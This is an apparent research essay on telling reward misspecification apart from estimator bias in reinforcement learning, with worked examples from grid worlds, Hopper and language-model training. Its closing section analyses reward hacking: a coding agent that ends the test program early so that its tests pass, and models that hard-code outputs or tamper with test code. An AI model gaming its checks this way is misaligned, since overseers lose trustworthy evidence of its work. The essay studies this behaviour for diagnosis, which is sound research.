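Random rewards can greatly change this model's benchmark score, so a higher score does not show that a reward taught it mathematics. The calculation and the bandit support the claim that clipping favours likely choices, and the entropy measurements are consistent with it. There is also good evidence that the size of the gain depends on the prompt and on how familiar the test problems are. It is still unclear whether clipping bias causes the gain, because every comparison so far has changed the noise along with the bias.

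Coin flips make it possible to change one without the other. The average push from clipping has a known formula, −μ∇ρ above the cap and +μ∇ρ below the lower limit, and μ is about 0.48 for groups of 16 answers. An investigator could subtract this push from clipped updates or add it to unclipped ones. That gives four versions of training:

| | Noise of clipped updates | Noise of unclipped updates |
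|---|---|---|
| With the average push | Ordinary GRPO | Clipping removed, push added |
| Without the average push | GRPO, push subtracted | Clipping removed |

All four versions should have the same learning rate, the same number of updates and a prompt that gives the untrained model a good score. Each answer should appear in only one update per batch, so that the formula holds. If accuracy rises only in the versions with the push, clipping bias causes the gain. If it rises equally in all four, noise is enough to cause the gain. If it rises only with the noise of clipped updates, clipping helps by keeping training stable. Testing every model on both MATH-500 and newer problems would show how much of any gain depends on familiarity with the problems.

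The saved-batch comparison described earlier could give a preliminary answer with less compute, by measuring how strongly the average update promotes answers that contain code. A clearly positive result would show that clipping promotes code at that point in training, and a result near zero would count against Shao and colleagues' explanation.

The full experiment is feasible. Shao and colleagues report that one run takes about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, so sixteen runs of each version would take about 12,300 processor-hours.

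## Choices that belong to both the objective and the estimator

With coin-flip rewards, everyone can agree on the objective, so a consistent drift must come from the algorithm. Most training runs are less clear. All three tests treat the reward and the estimator as separate, so an investigator can change one and hold the other fixed. In specification gaming, an agent exploits a loophole in its task. DeepMind (2020) relied on the same separation in a post that attributes this behaviour to the task's specification "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm".

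A time limit, a discount or a rule for finished episodes can be part of the objective the designers want, or part of the estimator, chosen to make training easier. The code may look the same in both cases.

### Time limits that count as endings

Simulated robots usually train in episodes of fixed length. Designers may want the best result within that time, or they may want the robot to keep going indefinitely and reset it only to vary its experience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows what happens when the program treats every cut-off as a true ending, with no reward after it.

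In one of their examples, an agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, the discount is 0.99, and the program stops the episode after three steps. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. Without a time limit, a cell two moves away would be worth −1 + 0.99 × 49 = 47.5. But a third of the agent's moves from that cell are the last of an episode, so Q-learning arrives at

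(2/3)(−1 + 0.99 × 49) + (1/3)(−1) = 31.3.

The error grows with distance from the goal. Four moves from the larger goal, the learned value is 12.0 instead of 44.6. The 12.0 is lower than the value of 19 for a cell beside the smaller goal. The trained agent always heads for the nearer goal, even when it can't get there in time.

That policy is wrong whichever task the designers had in mind. If time is unlimited, the agent should go for the larger goal, and Pardo and colleagues got this behaviour by continuing to bootstrap at the cut-off. If the task really lasts three steps, the agent should stay put whenever both goals are out of reach. It can't learn to do so because it can't tell how many steps are left, and adding the remaining time to its input solved that problem. Scoring a better policy would reveal the failure in both cases, but choosing the right repair requires knowing whether the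 time limit is part of the task.

Agents controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trained with a 300-step limit and knew the remaining time. They learned to hop forward and then dive just before the end to gain a little distance. Whether the dive is a fault depends on the purpose of the limit. If the designers wanted the greatest distance in 300 steps, the dive is correct. If they wanted the robot to keep hopping, it looks like reward hacking, although the time limit caused it and the reward for each step may be fine. An agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours, after training in episodes of only 200 steps.

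A third Hopper agent, trained with no discount and no information about the remaining time, learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright. Under the same rewards, agents that knew the remaining time did much better on several of these tasks, which is evidence against blaming the bonus.

Time limits can also make the results of an estimator swap misleading. An earlier study found that Q-learning in a grid world got much worse as the replay buffer grew. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result over 30 seeds, but when they continued bootstrapping at the 200-step limit, buffer size made almost no difference. Someone who varied only the buffer size would have blamed replay for a problem that came largely from the handling of time limits.

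### The dropped discount

The gradient of a discounted objective is

∇J = E[Σ γᵗ Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)∇ln π(Aₜ|Sₜ)].

The discount appears twice in the policy gradient. It shrinks future rewards inside Q, and the factor γᵗ shrinks the updates from later steps. Most programs discount the rewards but omit γᵗ. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight omitted the factor, and only one of the eight accompanying papers pointed this out.

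A defender of the common update might say that it follows the gradient of some other sensible objective. Nota and Thomas prove that in general there is no such objective. In their counterexample, the agent makes at most two decisions. Action 1 in the first state leads to the second state, and action 1 there pays 1. Every other choice pays nothing. If σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂) are the probabilities of choosing action 1 in the two states, the common update averages

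(γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)).

If this were the gradient of a function, its first component would change with θ₂ at the same rate as its second changes with θ₁. The rates are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which differ whenever γ is below 1. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) traces the problem to the missing factor, without which the update doesn't properly account for how a change in the policy changes the states the agent visits.

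The update can also lead somewhere terrible. In another example, a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in every state. The first choice pays +1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2. The second choice pays −2 for action 1 and +2 for action 2, followed by a further +100 or −100 respectively. With a discount of 0, only the first reward counts, so J = 2p − 1 and the true gradient is 2p(1 − p), or 0.5 at even odds. The common update gives the second choice full weight and averages

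2p(1 − p) − 4p(1 − p) = −2p(1 − p),

or −0.5 at even odds. The agent ends up choosing action 2 every time. It earns −1 with the discount and −99 without it, the lowest possible totals under both objectives, while action 1 would have earned 1 and 99. A discount of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that long tasks can produce similar examples at 0.99 or higher.

Teams can also disagree about the discount, because it can determine which behaviour is best, as in the textbook's two loops. With a discount of γ = ½, a reward of 1 now is worth more than a reward of 2 two steps later. A team that wanted the highest total reward would call the discount a source of estimator bias. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) takes this view and shows that the bias of the common update, measured against the undiscounted gradient, has an upper bound proportional to 1 − γ.

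Restoring the missing factor γᵗ could make an agent behave worse. At a discount of 0.99, γᵗ is 0.0066 by step 500, so an agent using the correct gradient would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode. If a robot then began to stumble late in its walks, the fault would lie with the designers' choice of an objective that barely counts those steps, not with the new estimator. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods without the factor work well in practice, for reasons that remain unclear.

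Their October 2026 revision states that the theorem covers updates summed over an episode, with fresh data from the current policy and exact action values. The theorem doesn't automatically apply to algorithms that replay old data or add a bonus for varied actions. Without a discount, as in the language-model objective given earlier, there is no factor to drop.

### Zero reward after the end

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from demonstrations without a hand-written reward. A network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent gets a higher reward for steps that look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert, two common rewards are −ln(1 − D), which is never negative, and ln D, which is never positive.

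Programs usually give zero reward after an episode ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that this choice affects what the agent learns. If every step earns a positive reward, the agent gains by prolonging the episode, and if every step earns a negative reward, it gains by ending the episode early, whatever the demonstrations contain.

They illustrate the first case with an expert that moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and only then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives D = ½ for the step from state 1 to state 2, ⅔ for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back. The rewards are therefore 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount of 0.99, the two returns are

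expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78,

loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44.

The loop scores higher than the demonstration, so even an exact algorithm would prefer it. That makes the problem reward misspecification, although nobody chose to reward loops and the mistake is in how finished episodes are handled. Because the discriminator changes during training, an investigator has to score both behaviours with the same saved copy of it.

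Kostrikov and colleagues measured this effect on Hopper by replacing the trained discriminator with one that always output 0.5. The agent saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward at every step, yet it reached about 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score. It also outperformed an agent that copied the expert's actions directly. A good result on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned from its demonstrations.

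On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the same kind of reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by having the discriminator also assign a reward to the state that follows the end of an episode. In the three-state example, suppose that this state earns 0.69 per step forever. The expert reaches it two steps sooner than the loop does, and the expert's return is now about 0.69 higher.

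### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

The algorithm can also hide a bad reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents only on a fixed set of recordings, replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several Hopper datasets, these agents often outperformed both the policy that had produced the recordings and a policy trained to imitate them. In a few cases they outperformed agents trained on the true rewards.

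Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions whose consequences the data doesn't cover. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the reward in the data without leaving the situations that the data covers. A Hopper recording, for example, stops when the robot falls, so the robot has to stay upright to remain within the data.

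Suppose that the algorithm assigns a reward of −2 to every step outside the data and discounts by 0.99. If all other rewards are zero, falling after 100 steps gives a return of −2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰/0.01 ≈ −73, while hopping forever gives 0. If the true reward is 1 per step and somebody reverses its sign, hopping forever gives −100. Falling after 100 steps gives about −137, of which −63 comes before the fall and −73 after it, so the agent keeps hopping even though every hop gives it a reward of −1.

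The result depends on how the program handles a fall. If it treated the fall as a terminal state with a value of zero, falling after 100 steps would earn −63, and the agent would do better by falling. Li and colleagues removed the final transitions from the Hopper and Walker recordings before training on wrong rewards, so their experiment also involves a choice about how to handle endings.

Suppose a team unknowingly trains on the reversed reward, then replaces the pessimistic algorithm with an accurate one that treats falls as endings. The robot starts to fall, but its score under the training reward rises from −100 to −63. The falls result from the mistake in the reward, which the old estimator had masked, though the team may blame the new estimator.

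The effect was weaker or absent in other datasets. All the HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so an agent that stays within the data doesn't necessarily run well. Training on wrong rewards there mostly gave results no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also did worse than true rewards on Hopper and Walker recordings from many different policies, which include both bad and good ways to stay within the data. CQL, a widely used algorithm, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on all the Walker datasets.

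Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control. They measure how much the data helps by dividing the best achievable return by the difference between that return and the worst of the three wrong-reward results. If the best return is 100 and the worst wrong-reward agent gets 80, the measure is 100/20 = 5. If that agent gets 20, the measure is 1.25. A high value means that good behaviour is weak evidence about the reward. The data can also hinder the behaviour the designers want, in which case even the right reward may not produce it.

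### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Designers often adjust the reward until a particular algorithm behaves well. All eight driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had done this. The reward may then contain corrections for the algorithm's errors.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how well such rewards carry over to other training settings. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 versions of the reward for Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world with food and water, and ranked the versions by how long the agents went without hunger. They then repeated the training with a different discount or learning rate and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11.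 Some reordering is reasonable when the discount changes, because J changes too. But the learning rate does not affect J, and the rankings were still nearly unrelated after it changed.

Changing the algorithm had similar effects. With one reward, the average score was 232,055 using Double DQN and 107 using A2C, an actor-critic method. A researcher who had tried only A2C might have concluded that the reward was bad.

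Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experienced practitioners to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. They solved each submitted reward by dynamic programming and found that 53% did not encode the task in every layout of the grid, so these rewards were misspecified whatever the algorithm. One practitioner gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Overfitting was a separate problem. Of 22 practitioners who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had already tried another that did much better with some standard algorithm.

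The corridor with two exits shows how such tuning can make an estimator swap misleading. Suppose the designers now want the agent to go left, because the ten actions at B give an average reward of 1 and going right gives 0. An engineer noticed that agents overvalue B by 1.54 and added a penalty of 1.54 for entering it. The one-sample agent's estimate for going left averages 1 − 1.54 + 1.54 = 1, and the agent goes left in about 97% of runs. For an agent with exact values, going left is worth −0.54, so it always goes right.

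The exact estimator makes no error, but it made the behaviour worse because the training reward, including the charge, wrongly ranks going right above the intended behaviour of going left. The old estimator overvalued B by 1.54, which happened to cancel the mistake in the reward. Scoring both choices with the training reward would reveal that mistake before anybody reran the training, because going left earns −0.54 and going right earns 0.

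Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) do this kind of tuning deliberately in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*. Their method searches for a reward and a discount that lead a given algorithm, after training, to the highest return under the designers' original reward. They prove that a flexible enough reward can make the common update, which omits γᵗ, equal to the correct discounted gradient. In Nota and Thomas's example with a discount of 0, deleting the rewards of −2 and +2 is enough. The update then averages 2p(1 − p), which is the true gradient, and the agent learns to choose action 1.

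The algorithm trains on an altered reward of this kind, but the designers never intended it to define the task, and it works as part of the estimator. An investigator should therefore score behaviours under both the altered and the original reward. The first score shows how well the algorithm optimised the signal it received, and the second shows whether the algorithm and the altered reward together achieved the designers' purpose.

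### Declaring the objective first

In all these cases, whether the fault lies in the objective or the estimator depends on what the designers meant to optimise. A workable rule is to write down the objective J in full before running any test, and to count only departures from it as estimator bias. Besides the reward terms, J has to specify the discount, the time limit, what ends an episode, what the agent earns afterwards, and any constraint, such as staying within the data. Bad behaviour that is optimal for the declared J is then a fault in the objective.

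| Choice | Verdict if it is part of the objective | Verdict if it is a training convenience |
|---|---|---|
| 300-step limit on Hopper | The final dive is optimal | The program wrongly ignores later rewards |
| Discount of ½ | Taking 1 now instead of 2 later is optimal | The discount biases the update |
| Zero after the end in imitation learning | The reward favours the loop | The program gives the end state the wrong value |
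| Charge for leaving the data | Staying upright can be optimal under a reversed reward | Pessimism is a bias that hides the reversed reward |
| Charge of 1.54 for entering B | The reward favours the wrong exit | The charge corrects a biased estimate |

However, whether a team declares the discount part of the task or a training convenience is partly a matter of choice. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any discounted problem can be turned into an undiscounted one by multiplying the discount into the reward. For example, a reward of 2 that arrives two steps later under a discount of ½ is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 with no discount. Booth and colleagues observe that the discount is formally part of the task, although practitioners usually choose it to help the algorithm learn. A team could therefore avoid blaming its reward by calling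 the discount a training convenience, or avoid blaming its algorithm by calling the discount part of the task.

Writing the declaration before running the tests makes this harder, because the team doesn't yet know which version will suit it. Each version also has a drawback. A team that declares the 300-step limit part of Hopper's objective can't blame the algorithm for the dive, so it has to accept the dive or admit that the objective is wrong. Moving the discount into the reward changes what the fault is called but doesn't change J, so the same policy remains optimal and the same comparison of scores applies.

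When two definitions of the objective are reasonable, the investigator can test the agent under both. Nota and Thomas's agent that always chooses action 2 gets the worst possible return with and without the discount, so it fails under either definition. The Hopper dive, however, is optimal for a 300-step task but a mistake in an endless one. If nobody recorded which task the designers intended, the investigator can't tell from the scores whether the algorithm was at fault.

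## Reading the three tests together

Once a team has declared its objective, it can run all three tests on the same agent. The corridor with two exits shows how the results combine. The designers want the agent to go right, but the mistaken reward makes going left worth +0.1 instead of −0.1.

| | Correct reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|
| J(right) − J(left) | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Predicted minus realised return for going left | 1.54 | 1.54 |
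| Runs going left, one-sample maximum | 99.8% | 99.96% |
| Runs going left, double estimator, one sample per set | 46% | 54% |
| Runs going left, double estimator, 1,000 samples per set | 0.08% | 99.92% |

The gap is the same in both columns, so it cannot rule out a bad reward. The scores distinguish the two cases immediately, and the estimator swap does so given enough data. With one sample per action in each set, an investigator needs about 1,200 runs for an 80% chance of showing that the agent under the correct reward goes left less than half the time.

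### Patterns of results

Other agents can produce other combinations:

| Higher score under J | Predicted minus realised | After the swap | Diagnosis supported | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Large | Behaviour goes, J rises | Estimator bias caused the behaviour | The swap also changed the noise, step length or exploration |
| Intended | Near zero | Behaviour goes, J rises | The policy update is biased, though the value estimates are accurate | The new estimator explores more |
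| Intended | Near zero | Behaviour stays | Poor exploration, too little training or a limited model | The replacement has the same bias |
| Intended | Large | Behaviour stays | The behaviour does not depend on the measured bias | The replacement is still biased, or the agent cannot recover |
| Intended | Large | A new bad behaviour outscores the intended one | Both are at fault, and the old estimator hid a loophole | A better demonstration would outscore the new behaviour |
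| Learned, or a tie | Near zero | Behaviour stays | Bad reward | The demonstration was clumsy |
| Learned, or a tie | Large | Behaviour stays | Bad reward, plus a bias that does not decide the behaviour | The demonstration was clumsy and the replacement is still biased |
| Learned, or a tie | Either | Behaviour goes, J falls | Bad reward, and the replacement optimises it less well | The demonstration was clumsy and the new runs collapsed |
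| Learned, or a tie | Large | Behaviour goes, J rises | The old estimator missed a better policy | The better policy is also unintended |

Poor exploration is easy to mistake for a bad reward. In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) describes a teaching program in which an agent should walk eight steps across a small grid to a goal worth 10. Students can change the reward for falling into a pit, which ends the episode. The agent ended in a pit in all ten runs with a pit reward of +5, and again in all ten with +20.

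Each ordinary step costs 0.1 and the discount is 0.95, so the nearest pit, four steps away, is worth

−0.1(1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³ × 5 = 4.0

when the pit pays 5, and 16.86 when it pays 20. Walking to the goal is worth 6.38. At +20 the reward is wrong, and at +5 the agent simply hasn't explored enough, because it falls into the pit before it can find the goal. The break-even pit reward is 7.774. Jueng at first misread the +5 case as reward hacking.

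An agent that keeps falling into the same pit should learn to predict its return accurately, so the gap would be near zero at either reward. With exact computation, the agent goes to the goal at +5, but this removes the exploration problem along with any estimator error. If a behaviour disappears only under exact computation, the team can conclude that J doesn't favour it, but not that the estimator was biased.

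A collapse after a swap can also have several causes. *What Broke & Why* lists three for language models, each needing a different fix: clipping that keeps unlikely tokens from becoming more probable (early signs at steps 20–50), prompts on which every answer passes or every answer fails (steps 30–80), and a learning rate that stays at its peak while the policy narrows (steps 80–200).

### When both are at fault

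A bad reward and a biased estimator can both contribute to a behaviour. To measure their effects, a team can train four versions of the agent and record how often the behaviour occurs in each:

| | Original estimator | Replacement estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | a | b |
| Corrected reward | c | d |

The two main effects and the interaction are

reward effect = [(a − c) + (b − d)] / 2,

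estimator effect = [(a − b) + (c − d)] / 2,

interaction = (a − c) − (b − d).

The reward effect is the average drop from correcting the reward, and the estimator effect is the average drop from replacing the estimator. The interaction is the extra drop from correcting the reward when the original estimator is in place.

In an invented example, a language model makes up citations in 60% of its answers. Replacing the estimator lowers this to 20%, correcting the reward lowers it to 15%, and doing both lowers it to 10%. The reward effect is (45 + 10)/2 = 27.5 points, the estimator effect is (40 + 5)/2 = 22.5, and the interaction is 45 − 10 = 35.

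The share of the 50-point drop due to the reward depends on which repair the team makes first, unless the interaction is zero. Correcting the reward first removes 45 points, or 90% of the total. If the team replaces the estimator first, correcting the reward removes only 10 points, or 20%. Averaging the two orders gives 55%, but that is just a convention for splitting a drop that either repair could mostly have produced alone.

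The interaction can also be negative, as it is in the corridor when the agent takes 100 samples per action. With the mistaken reward and the plain maximum, the agent goes left in practically every run. Correcting only the reward lowers this to 82% of runs, switching only to the double estimator lowers it to 84%, and doing both lowers it to 16%. A team that tried each repair separately might conclude that neither the reward nor the estimator was to blame, although together they account for most of the behaviour.

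Before training the four versions, the team should check that the corrected reward ranks the intended behaviour above the learned one. The team also needs more runs to measure the interaction as precisely as a main effect. If results from the four versions are equally noisy, it needs four times as many, because the interaction's standard error is twice that of a main effect for the same number of runs.

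All four cells of a reward-by-estimator comparison need the same outcome measure. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics in a two-by-two design. The prompt and reward required the answer either after four hash signs or inside a box, and the estimator was either GRPO or Reinforce++, another policy-gradient method. Scores rose by 68.3 points under GRPO and 68.7 under Reinforce++ with the hash format, and by 7.9 and 6.6 points, respectively, with the box format.

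These gains give a reward effect of 61.3 points, an estimator effect of 0.5 and an interaction of −1.7. The reward effect is so large because the model started at 7.1% with the hash format and 68.8% with the box. All four versions finished between 75.4% and 76.7%, and the reward effect calculated from those final scores is −0.4. Each version was also scored by its own reward, so the cells did not measure quite the same thing. A team studying a bad behaviour should count it by the same rule in every cell. Chang and colleagues ran one seed per cell, which is too few to tell effects of less than two points from noise.

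The estimator effect can change with the batch size. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic, in more than 1,200 training runs. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. A two-by-two experiment at a single batch size could therefore find an estimator effect that disappears or reverses at another.

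### Starting with the cheapest test

The costs of the tests differ enormously. Wei and colleagues also trained agents to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. They estimate that 200 GRPO updates, each on 512 attempts, took 342 GPU-hours, and that generating the attempts took about 80% of the time in such runs. At that rate, an investigation of one of these agents would cost roughly:

| Step | Amount of work | GPU-hours |
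|---|---|---|
| Score the intended and learned behaviours | 512 attempts each | 3 |
| Compare gradients at one checkpoint | 8,192 attempts, two estimators | 33 |
| Continue training from a checkpoint with each estimator | Five pairs of 50 updates | 855 |
| Retrain all four versions in full | Five runs of each, 200 updates | 6,840 |

Scoring comes first because it takes little work and can settle the most important question. If the learned behaviour clearly outscores the best version of the intended one, a team that only wants to repair the agent can stop testing, correct the reward and train again. If the intended behaviour clearly scores higher, the team can drop the claim that the reward favours the bad behaviour. It needs more tests only if it wants to know what went wrong in training.

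The next step is to measure the gap between predicted and realised returns, if the agent has a value function, or to compare gradients on saved batches. The same attempts can serve for both scoring and gradients, which avoids paying for the generation twice. Wei and colleagues approximate the expected cosine similarity between a batch's gradient and the true gradient as

c / √(1 + ν/B),

where B is the batch size, c is the cosine similarity between the estimator's average gradient and the true one, and ν measures its noise. A larger batch reduces the effect of the noise but can't raise the similarity above c. An investigator can therefore combine saved batches into larger ones and see where the similarity levels off. In HalfCheetah with 200 steps per episode, GRPO's ν averaged about 4,000, so a batch of 4,000 attempts would reach only about 71% of its limit.

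In small problems, this check can use the exact gradient. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a logic problem with 4,096 possible subsets, few enough to compute the gradient by enumeration. The researchers applied three estimators to the same 8,192 groups of six trajectories. Two approached the exact gradient as the sample grew, but the third, which subtracts the plain group mean, settled at a fixed distance from it.

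A gap, a gradient whose direction differs from the reference, or a gradient that agrees with it is not enough reason for the team to stop investigating. Wei and colleagues caution that their comparisons at a fixed policy do not guarantee results over many updates.

The team can next fork the run by copying a saved checkpoint and continuing one copy with each estimator. Both copies should restart in the same way, with the same running averages in the optimiser. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports a similar control for world models, networks that learn to predict an environment. Resetting the optimiser harmed one run moderately and left another healthy, so the researchers ruled out a restart as the cause of an earlier collapse. Five of eight seeds trained with identical code also collapsed, so a single pair of forks would show very little.

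The team can read a fork like any other estimator swap, but if the behaviour stays, the team can conclude less, because the earlier training may already have done lasting damage. Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, took 23 checkpoints from a healthy run and temporarily reversed the sign of some advantages at random before letting training continue normally. The return fell by less than 30% in 11 cases, by 30–50% in eight and by at least half in four. One of the deepest collapses did not recover in the time available, even though the sign reversals had stopped. The team should therefore fork from a point before the behaviour spreads.

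A full rerun is worthwhile when the behaviour appears too early for the team to fork the run, when the forks give conflicting results, or when the team needs to measure the interaction. Otherwise, the team can stop testing once every remaining explanation requires the same repair. If the explanations require different repairs and the team lacks the resources for the next test, the cause remains unresolved.

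### Planting known faults

A team can check the tests by planting faults in an agent that normally trains well. Some runs get a bad reward, some get a biased estimator, some get both and some get neither. Someone who does not know which faults each run has then applies the tests. Even if that person classifies all 20 runs correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% upper confidence limit.

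Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) offer a source of realistic faults in *μPRL*. They collected real reinforcement-learning faults from code repositories and wrote a program that inserts similar ones, a technique called mutation testing. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) found that whether a planted fault counts as detected can depend on how detection is defined, so the team should choose its definition before seeing any results.

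The planted fault also has to be large enough to change the best choice. A pit reward of +5 in Jueng's grid would be a poor test of whether investigators can recognise a bad reward, because the goal still scores higher. *CARE-VI* (2026) plants a bias in a problem where an action a between −1 and 1 has the true value 1 − a². The best action is 0, with a value of 1. An action of 0.55 is worth only 0.70, but the planted error raises one of its estimates to 1.15, above the value of the best action. A method that used the same estimates to choose and value actions built up a lasting overestimate, while methods with a separate evaluator kept the bias near zero.

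In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) introduced both kinds of corruption into the training of simulated robots. They wanted to know whether training could look stable while true performance got worse, not to validate these tests. They trained agents with PPO for a million steps on the correct reward, then continued with corrupted training for another 250,000 to one million steps. In one condition they subtracted 1 from every reward. In the other they left the reward alone and reversed the sign of each advantage with probability p. They used five seeds per setting and evaluated every policy on the clean reward.

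| Corruption | After 250,000 steps | After 500,000 steps | After 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, reward reduced by 1 | 2,046 | 1,990 | 1,862 |
| Hopper, p = 0.3 | 2,868 | 3,191 | 2,496 |
| Hopper, p = 0.5 | 1,493 | 1,388 | 494 |
| Hopper, p = 0.7 | 336 | 151 | 49 |
| Walker, p = 0.3 | 2,417 | 2,489 | 2,623 |
| Walker, p = 0.5 | 2,053 | 1,593 | 1,290 |
| Walker, p = 0.7 | 1,148 | 319 | 44 |

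Hopper's average return before the reward corruption was 3,193, so the losses in its first row are between 36% and 42%. After 750,000 steps the loss was 30%. Walker's returns at p = 0.3 ended 14.5% above their earlier level, which suggests that the agents were still improving when the corruption began. Comparing the corrupted runs with runs that continued without corruption would therefore measure the damage better.

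Reversing the sign of the advantage with probability p multiplies its average by 1 − 2p. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives the same factor for a language-model experiment in which one random draw can reverse the rewards of a whole group of answers. At p = 0.3 the factor is 0.4, so the average update is smaller but still in the right direction. The factor is zero at p = 0.5 and −0.4 at p = 0.7, where the average update pushes the policy towards lower reward.

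The flips also add noise with a variance of 4p(1 − p) times the squared advantage. This factor is 0.84 for both p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, so the two conditions differ in the direction of the average update but not in the noise from the flips. After a million corrupted steps, Hopper's return was 2,496 at p = 0.3 and 49 at p = 0.7, which is strong evidence that the direction of the bias caused the difference. But Hopper also lost 84% of its return at p = 0.5, where the average update is zero apart from any effect of clipping, so a large loss is not always a sign of estimator bias.

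In the sign-flip runs that collapsed, scoring would correctly suggest that the reward is not at fault, because the earlier policy earns far more than the later one under the unchanged training reward. Comparing predicted and realised returns might miss the fault. If the program computes the critic's targets before it flips the signs, the critic can stay accurate while the policy gets worse. Comparing gradients at p = 0.7 would reveal the reversed direction.

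The reduced reward is a less suitable test case for reward misspecification. A Hopper episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so subtracting 1 per step leaves the original policy with a score of at least 2,193. The policy after 250,000 corrupted steps scores only 2,046 even before the subtraction. Without discounting, the original policy scores higher under the corrupted reward, which would count as a failure to maximise J under the scoring test. A discounted comparison would also require the length of each episode.

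Part of the decline may have come from the critic, which had learned the old reward. With the discount of 0.99, its predictions would have been up to 100 too high when the corruption began. This gap between predicted and realised returns would have shrunk as the critic adjusted.

Subtracting 5 per step would create a clearer fault in the reward. A robot that hopped for 1,000 steps and earned 3,193 under the clean reward would then score −1,807, while one that fell within 20 steps would lose at most about 100. Falling would also score higher than hopping when rewards are discounted, so a correct scoring test should identify the reward as the problem.

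## What safety papers should report

How much a paper has to report depends on how much it claims. A team with the code and checkpoints can run all three tests itself, but readers have only what the researchers published. That is often enough to show that an agent misbehaved, but not why.

### Four claims about one behaviour

Suppose a coding agent passes its tests by ending the test program before any check runs. A paper could make four claims about this agent, each needing more evidence than the one before.

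A paper that claims "the agent exits early" should report the number of early exits over a stated set of tasks, the rule for counting them, and the number of training runs. The count is evidence of the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't establish the cause.

A paper that claims the reward favours exiting early should report what the intended behaviour scores under the training reward. If every pass earns 1, a correct program and an early exit earn the same reward. The scores of whole policies show how much the agent gains by switching. If an honest agent solves 40% of the problems, its expected reward J is 0.4, while an agent that always passes by exiting early has a J of 1.

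"Optimising this reward produces early exits" is a claim about training in general. One algorithm may reach the loophole because of its own bias, and another may never reach it. If the starting model exits early in one answer out of 10,000, a run that samples 1,024 answers per batch will initially produce an early exit about once in ten batches. To support the claim, a paper therefore needs to test a second estimator, run each estimator several times, and report the objective J for every run.

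"The agent wants reward" is a claim about motive, and the evidence for the other three claims doesn't establish it. An agent may exit early because it has learned that a certain command tends to work, because it is trying to make the tests pass and takes that to be the task, or because it chooses whatever it expects to raise the number that the training program records. The agent wants reward only in the third case.

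The main argument against reading a motive into the reward hacking of 2025 is that language models exploited badly specified tasks, by hard-coding expected outputs and tampering with test code. An agent that wanted reward for its own sake would go after the signal itself, for example by looking for whatever input makes its reward model give the highest score. Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that came before a reward, which need not include any thought about reward. In an extreme case, a model trained with coin-flip rewards wrote more Python, even though no behaviour could have earned it more reward.

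The best reply is that language models, unlike maze robots, have read about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore think about what the grader will accept early in training, and training can then strengthen that thought. An agent that takes "the task" to be whatever the checker accepts is also closer to pursuing reward than to pursuing what its designers wanted. This makes a reward-seeking motive more plausible in future models, but it doesn't show that a particular model has one.

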